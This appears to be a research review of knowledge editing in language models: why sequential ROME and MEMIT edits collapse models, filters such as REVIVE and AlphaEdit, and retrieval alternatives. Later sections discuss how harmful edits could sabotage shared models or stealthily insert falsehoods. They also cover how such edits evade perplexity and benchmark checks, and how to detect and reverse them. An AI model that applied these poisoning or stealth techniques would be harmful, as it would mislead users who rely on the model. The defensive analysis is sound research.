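Each channel responds to one input direction, v, and produces one output direction, u. Its strength is the singular value σ. The dominant singular directions are the input and output directions of the strongest channels.

Much of Llama 3 8B's performance depends on a few strong channels. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the feed-forward matrices using only the strongest channels, whose singular values made up 5% of the total, and the model kept about 63% of its performance on GLUE. They then added random changes of equal size to different groups of channels. Changes to the strongest groups sharply reduced performance, while changes to the weakest had little effect. This shows that the effect of a change on performance depends on its direction as well as its size.

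Next, the researchers made 2,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 3 in 20 rounds of 100. Performance held for about 1,000 edits, then fell quickly, and by the end the model had lost almost all of the edits and its general abilities. The dominant directions gradually rotated until they were nearly at right angles to where they began. But the measure of the dominant channels as a group dropped sharply only after about 1,500 edits, well after performance began to fall. Performance and this measure both declined, but the timing doesn't establish that one decline caused the other.

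A filter called REVIVE is a more direct test. It expresses each update in terms of the matrix's channels, removes every part that involves a dominant input or output direction, and adds the rest to the weights. After 10,000 edits, Llama 3 models with the filter kept an average of 86% of their GLUE performance. Without it, models edited with MEMIT had fallen to nearly zero by 3,000 edits. The filter also helped MEND, the method that had failed on ordinary edits in Yang's tests. After 1,000 ZsRE edits with MEND, GPT-J gave 81% of the new answers with the filter and none without it.

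The longest test on COUNTERFACT used 20,000 edits. MEMIT with the filter still made the new fact more probable than the old one 92% of the time, but it scored 57% on neighboring facts, compared with 90% for the unedited model. The filter delays the loss of general abilities far better than it protects related facts.

It is also unclear how much of the filter's benefit comes from protecting particular directions, because the filter also makes the total change much smaller. Over 10,000 MEMIT edits, one measure of the size of a GPT-J weight matrix rose from 106 to 20,947 without the filter and to 163 with it. Limiting size alone may not be enough, since PRUNE, an editing method that caps the largest singular values of an update, also did badly in these tests. But PRUNE evidently limited size much less than the filter did, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

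### Fragile directions in the hidden states

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, locate the weakness instead in hidden states, the vectors a model computes as it reads text. Across many texts, these vectors vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. In one late layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the largest singular value of the hidden states is more than 100 million times the smallest.

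Ren and colleagues argue that an edit can distort low-variance directions of the hidden state because even a small shift there can be large relative to the usual signal. Suppose an edit shifts the hidden state by 1 unit in each of two directions, and the usual signal is 100 units in the first and 0.001 in the second. The shift is 1% of the first signal and 1,000 times the second. They argue that such distortions add up over many edits and spread through later layers.

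The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that the model depends on those directions. The researchers say that large relative changes do not directly imply failure, and they present the theory as a hypothesis. To connect it to behavior, they measured the correlation between relative change and editing performance as edits accumulated. For success on the edited questions, the rank correlation was −0.96 for MEMIT and −0.86 for ROME, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. For AlphaEdit, a newer method that declines more slowly, it was −0.20, too weak to distinguish from zero. Even the strong correlations are hard to interpret, because anything that grows with the number of edits would correlate with the damage.

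Their single-edit measurements raise a further doubt, because part of the measured shift may come from something other than the edit. After one edit to Llama 3.1 with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit, the shift exceeded the usual signal in 4,095 of 4,096 directions in that late layer, yet the models still worked. The average size of the shift was also 9.00 for all three methods, and different algorithms would be unlikely to agree so closely.

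### Do the two explanations conflict?

Zhang's group finds that the strongest directions in the weights are fragile, while Ren's group finds that the weakest directions in the hidden states are. Both can be true because a direction can be strong in the weights and weak in the hidden states. For example, if a matrix multiplies a vector's first coordinate by 10 and its second by 1, the first coordinate is the matrix's dominant direction. But if ordinary inputs vary by only 0.001 in the first coordinate and by 1 in the second, the outputs vary by 0.01 and 1, so the first coordinate is the low-variance direction of the hidden states.

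The two groups also measure different kinds of harm, so both could be right. Zhang's experiment measures which changes reduce test scores, while Ren's theory addresses which changes are large compared with the normal signal.

Even so, the evidence for dominant directions is stronger, and some of it comes from Ren et al.'s own measurements. They compared the hidden-state directions of Llama 3.1 before and after editing, on a scale where 1 means full alignment. With ROME, the ten strongest directions scored 0.97 after 10 edits, 0.27 after 20 and 0.03 after 50, while success on edited questions fell from 73% to 43% to 2%. With AlphaEdit, the ten strongest directions still scored 0.96 after the full sequence, and the model kept working.

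The weaker directions did not reliably indicate collapse. When the comparison included the 2,000 strongest directions, many of them weak, alignment was close to zero after a single edit with either method. With AlphaEdit, it rose to 0.94 after the second edit and fell to 0.002 after the fourth, which suggests that the measurement is unstable. These results concern hidden-state directions, so they support Zhang's account only indirectly. Zhang's group also has an advantage because it intervened on the directions it studied, while Ren's group relied on correlations.

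(Ren's group ran ROME through EasyEdit, which still showed the original failure in July 2026, so this collapse within 50 edits is not a test of the repaired method.)

### AlphaEdit's mixed record

Both groups tested AlphaEdit, a method designed for long sequences of edits. It collects the model's internal vectors for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and restricts each update to directions in which those vectors have little or no component, so the edited layer's output for existing knowledge should stay almost the same.

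In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, Llama 3 withstood far more edits with AlphaEdit than with MEMIT, but its general abilities still collapsed after about 8,000. The outcome also depended on the dataset. After 10,000 ZsRE edits, the model still gave 91% of the new answers, but after the same number of COUNTERFACT edits, it assigned the new fact a higher probability than the old one on only 57% of rephrased prompts, not far above chance.

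Ren and colleagues found that AlphaEdit preserved mathematical ability well over a shorter run. They edited a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and tested it on five sets of mathematics problems. Its average score was 53.5% before editing and 53.1% after 100 AlphaEdit edits, while 100 ROME edits reduced it to zero. This is consistent with the later collapse that Zhang's group found, since 100 edits is far fewer than 8,000.

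But the edits damaged knowledge even when they did not reduce mathematical ability. On WikiData-counterfact, another set of false facts, Llama 3.1's accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 30% to 1% after the full sequence of AlphaEdit edits. The researchers could not get AlphaEdit to work at all on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

### Leaving the weights alone

A model can also use new facts without changes to its weights. Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR) stores new facts as text, finds the ones relevant to each question, and adds them to the prompt. Ren and colleagues compared SCR with the editing methods. Their test was stricter than most because the model had to write out its answer and a second model judged whether the meaning was right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Llama 3.1 8B after the full sequence of ZsRE edits.

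| Question type | Unedited | ROME | AlphaEdit | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited fact | 2.7 | 0.0 | 69.5 | 84.4 |
| Edited fact, rephrased | 2.4 | 0.0 | 55.5 | 75.6 |
| Unrelated fact | 14.3 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 16.0 |
| Reasoning from the edited fact | 3.7 | 0.0 | 8.6 | 46.4 |

The widest gap is in reasoning, where an edited model can often repeat the new fact but seldom use it to work out something else. In reasoning models, an edit could produce the right next word, but the model's chain of reasoning could then lead back to the old fact.

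SCR had the best average in each of these comparisons, but not the best score on every measure. For example, Qwen3 14B answered 68% of the edited questions correctly after single ROME edits, compared with 49% with SCR. Three of the paper's five authors also developed SCR, so a comparison by another group would be useful.

Adding a fact to a retrieval system is quick, but each answer is slower because the system must search its store and process a longer prompt. An edited model runs at its original speed. Its weights also contain the new facts, so someone who shares the model doesn't need to supply a separate store with it.

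## Could such an edit disable a shared model, and would a perplexity check catch it?

If one edit can make a language model useless, someone could in principle use it to sabotage a model that other people rely on. Gupta and colleagues mention this in one sentence of their January 2024 paper, calling disabling edits a potential source of adversarial attacks, but they did not test an attack. Their experiments show that an edit can do the damage, but not how an attacker would get it into a model that others use or why the attacker would choose this method over a simpler one.

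### How a harmful edit could reach a shared model

An attacker could upload a damaged copy of a model, change a copy already in use, or submit a fact to a system that edits the model automatically. Gupta's group tried none of these, so the comparison between them is based on reasoning, not experiments.

Uploading a damaged copy of a model is easy. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that sites such as Hugging Face let people download a model, modify it and share the result, and that nobody verifies the uploader's account of the changes. The copy can have a name similar to the original's. But a collapsed model would do the same harm as a file of random numbers, because it produces nonsense from the first prompt and most people who downloaded it would soon look for another copy.

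Someone with write access to a model in use does not need a special edit to disable it, because they could overwrite the weights instead. ROME changes only one matrix, but a basic integrity check would still detect the edit. A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, changes if any of the weights do.

A harmful edit is most useful to an attacker who cannot change the weights directly. Suppose an operator keeps a model up to date by accepting facts from users and inserting them with the original ROME code. An outsider could then disable the model just by submitting the right fact. Checking that the fact is true would not prevent this, because the edit that made GPT-J produce a row of brackets inserted the true fact that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter. An honest user could therefore cause the same failure by accident.

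This scenario requires a vulnerable combination of model and editing method, and an operator who releases edits without testing them. Using the same key throughout ROME's formula prevents a single edit from collapsing the model. It may not protect an operator who accepts many edits, since fewer than 60 hard edits with MEMIT collapsed GPT-J and Llama 2. It is also unclear how many operators work this way. Youssef and colleagues review the misuse of editing at length but describe no service that edits a shared model on request.

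### Sabotage or stealth

The same review lists four malicious uses of editing, but disabling the model is not one of them: planting backdoors, adding bias, removing safety training and spreading misinformation. Collapse comes up only as an objection to the review's main argument, since attackers would have little use for editing if it made models unusable. Youssef and colleagues reply that the corrected versions of ROME have largely fixed the problem.

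They and Gupta's group consider different attackers. Someone spreading a falsehood needs the model to keep working so that people will trust it, while a saboteur wants it to stop working.

Experiments support the concern about falsehoods. In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) used ROME to insert false claims into Llama 3 8B, such as that vaccines contain microchips. The model then gave the false answer to 90% of the test questions about common knowledge. Its general abilities hardly changed. Averaged over five separate misinformation edits, accuracy fell from 62.4% to 61.1% on a set of yes-or-no questions and from 35.8% to 35.2% on Natural Questions, a test of factual recall. Edits that corrected the model's mistakes had similar effects, so these scores could not be used to tell malicious edits from helpful ones.

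Five edits are too few to show much about rare failures, and Llama 3's start marker protects it from the usual kind of collapse. The GSM8K test of school mathematics problems also looks too lenient to reveal damage, because the unedited model scored 99.6% on it, which is implausibly high for a model of its size and date.

In *EditRisk-Bench*, Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran the same four tests on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B after five malicious edits in a row. When the edits used ROME to insert misinformation, no score fell by more than 1.3 points. (Their results for bias edits match those of Chen's group to the last digit, so they add no independent evidence.) But another table in the paper shows that only 42% of the model's answers to unrelated questions stayed the same after ROME edits, so whether an edit looks stealthy depends on which questions the defender asks.

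Hidden falsehoods are still a more serious threat than collapse. Researchers have demonstrated them, and users may dismiss a wrong answer as an ordinary mistake, whereas a collapsed model is hard to miss.

### Other small changes that break a model

An attacker with write access can also ruin some models by changing far fewer numbers than ROME does. Earlier research had identified "super weights", individual weights whose removal leaves a model unable to predict text. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, set the published super weights of five models to zero. Zeroing Mistral-7B's one super weight cut its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice science questions, from 80% to 26%, about the level of guessing. Zeroing three weights in Llama 3 8B cut its accuracy from 81% to 25%. Both models have the start marker that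 protects against ROME's most common failure, but it did not prevent these drops.

The effect may not be universal. In five other models, the researchers zeroed two of the largest weights and saw no measurable change. Large weights are evidently not always critical, and these models may have super weights elsewhere or none at all.

Someone who controls a model's fine-tuning examples can also teach it never to end its answers, so that every request ties up the server. Unlike sending a harmful fact to an automatic updater, these methods require control over the weights or the training data.

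### How well perplexity tracks damage

To test whether perplexity reliably shows that a model has collapsed, Yang and colleagues made 23 edited versions of each of their three models, each with a different perplexity. Twenty were spread between the original model's perplexity and 1,000, and the other three were near 5,000, 10,000 and 50,000. The researchers used whatever edits produced the perplexity they needed. For example, a single ROME edit raised Llama 2's perplexity to 9,613, and 18 successive fine-tuning edits raised it to 97.

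They then ran GPT-2-XL and GPT-J through three benchmarks and Llama 2 through six. Higher perplexity generally went with lower scores, and the rank correlation was statistically significant for every benchmark (p < 0.01). They calculated perplexity on 1,000 English sentences from a collection of 10,000, but report that the number of sentences made little difference to the correlations, so the check can be quick. Their search for harmful edits used 50 sentences, and making and checking each edit took roughly ten seconds on average.

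Correlations over such a wide range are an easy test to pass, since the versions ran from healthy models to ruined ones. Even so, the scores that researchers normally use to judge edits can fail it. Yang and colleagues' comparison of the Motion and Vanderbilt edits to GPT-2-XL, which showed that locality can mislead, covered two other standard scores as well:

| Measure | Motion edit (model broken) | Vanderbilt edit (model healthy) |
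|---|---|---|
| PIQA accuracy (chance is 0.5) | 0.546 | 0.708 |
| Perplexity | 6,275 | 68 |
| Locality | 1 | 0 |
| Similarity to reference texts | 69.1 | 43.7 |
| Entropy of generated text | 612 | 643 |

The broken model also scored better on similarity, as it did on locality. Entropy here measures the variety of two- and three-word sequences in a model's output, and it falls when the model repeats itself. It was only 5% lower in the broken model, which was evidently producing varied nonsense. The researchers suggest that locality fails to detect the damage because the test uses too few questions and requires only simple completions. The two examples were chosen, so they show that these scores can mislead but not how often.

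### Damage that perplexity misses

A model can lose much of its knowledge long before its perplexity passes the collapse threshold of 1,000, as the Yang group's own results for Llama 2 show. The scores below are for the model before editing and after 107 ordinary edits in sequence.

| Test | Original | ROME | MEMIT | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 37 | 38 | 100 | |
| HellaSwag | 0.571 | 0.566 | 0.475 | 0.250 |
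| MMLU (4 of its 57 subjects) | 0.369 | 0.368 | 0.283 | 0.250 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.204 | 0.189 | 0.069 | 0.000 |
| Natural Questions | 0.186 | 0.173 | 0.012 | 0.000 |

After the MEMIT edits, perplexity was only a tenth of the alarm level, but the model had lost 94% of its score on Natural Questions. Yang and colleagues write that MEMIT preserved the model's capabilities in this test, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. They also note that the correlations were weaker for Natural Questions and SQuAD 2.0, because scores on those tests reached their minimum early.

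Perplexity can miss a loss of knowledge because it averages over every token, and most tokens in ordinary prose don't depend on a particular fact. Suppose one token in 50 does depend on one, and an edit makes the model 1,000 times less likely to predict those tokens correctly. The average negative log-likelihood rises by ln(1,000)/50, or about 0.14, which raises perplexity by only 15%. The model would have lost most of its factual knowledge, but a starting perplexity of 37 would rise only to about 42.

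A stricter limit would help. MEMIT's edits nearly tripled Llama 2's perplexity, whereas none of 1,000 ordinary single edits with ROME pushed it above 37. An alarm set at one and a half times the original level, for example, would have caught the damage without flagging normal edits. Yang and colleagues intended perplexity to reveal drastic changes, not to measure ability precisely. No limit would reliably catch a single inserted falsehood, because it changes the predictions for very few tokens. The test sentences are also all in English, so the check could miss damage to the model's ability to handle other languages or computer code.

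Conversely, benchmarks can understate damage that perplexity reveals. When Subramanian and colleagues zeroed two super weights in OLMo-7B, its perplexity rose from 9.6 to 42,024, but its accuracy on ARC-Easy fell only from 73% to 61%. To answer a multiple-choice question, the model only has to assign the right option a higher probability than the other three, which it may still do when it can no longer write coherent text. A sensible check would therefore combine perplexity with questions that require the model to write out an answer.

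### Catching a harmful edit before release

An operator who automates model edits is well placed to stop a harmful one, because they have the original weights and control when each new version goes live. The size of the update is probably the easiest warning sign to check. ROME edits that disable a model change the edited layer's weights about 400 times as much as normal edits do on average, so a limit of 20 times the normal average would leave a wide margin on both sides. Yang and colleagues saw the same contrast in Llama 2 when they compared the weight changes from its worst edit with those from a harmless one.

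With ROME, the operator could check the formula's denominator before changing any weights, since values near zero produce the enormous updates. The operator would need to set either limit separately for each model and editing method. To catch slow damage, the operator would also have to track how far the weights have moved from their original values, because each edit in a long sequence can look normal.

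Measuring output entropy requires only some text generated by the model. This check would probably flag GPT-J's row of brackets, but the Motion edit shows why it cannot be the only one.

The safest procedure is to make each edit on a private copy, test the copy, and release it only if it passes. A harmful edit caught this way would waste a few seconds of computing and never reach users. The operator should also keep the previous weights in case a problem appears later. For ROME, this means storing one matrix per edit.

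People who download models have fewer ways to check them. A checksum published by the developer can confirm that a copy is unmodified, but it can't show that a fine-tuned version is safe. Youssef and colleagues want platforms to verify that a modified model came from the training its uploader describes. That would require access to the training data and settings, and possibly enough computing power to repeat the training. They also suggest badges for uploaders who declare their edits, which would reward honest people but not stop a saboteur.

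They also propose training models so that any edit made without a private key damages the model's general abilities. This would discourage people from planting falsehoods, but it would suit a saboteur, because any unauthorized edit would disable the model.

### Reversing an edit without the original weights

If the original weights are unavailable, a defender could try to remove the edit from the damaged ones. Mao and colleagues say that changes to the weights are difficult to undo, but they only tested methods for reversing the effects of false information supplied in the prompt. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, tried to reverse edits to the weights and had considerable success.

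Their method splits the edited matrix into channels by singular value decomposition. A ROME edit tends to show up in the strongest channels, so the researchers delete the top few and keep the rest. They tried this on 310 successful ROME edits to each of four models:

| Model | Channels deleted | Original answer restored | New fact still given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 11 | 94% | 1% |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80% | 2% |
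| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13 | 63% | 26% |

The researchers counted an answer as restored if its next token matched the original model's. They picked the best number of channels for each model using these same edits, so results on new edits might be somewhat worse. With the channels deleted, Llama 3 scored about as well on six language tasks as it had after the edit alone.

A defender must also work out which matrix to repair. In the GPT models, ROME makes the rows of the edited matrix unusually similar to one another, so the matrix stands out, but this does not happen in Llama 3. Youssef and colleagues also trained models to identify the inserted answer from the edited weights, with up to 99% accuracy. This helps expose a hidden falsehood but is little help with a model that has stopped working.

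The main reversal experiments did not test collapsed models separately. At the rate found in the full search, only about one of the 310 edits to GPT-2-XL would have caused collapse. Still, there is a good mathematical reason to expect the method to work on collapsed models. The edited matrix is W + Δ, where the edit Δ has rank one and so forms a single channel on its own. When Δ is far larger than anything in W, it becomes almost exactly the strongest channel of the sum. Deleting that channel should remove nearly all of the edit, along with only the small part of W that shares its input or output direction.

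Holmov's group has already shown that a mask can make such repairs, but unlike channel deletion, the mask must first be trained on other edits.

Damage from many edits would probably be harder to undo, because it is spread over more channels and often over several layers. After a batch of 1,000 MEMIT edits, deleting channels restored at most 59% of the original answers in GPT-J, 67% in Mistral-7B and 47% in Qwen2.5 7B.
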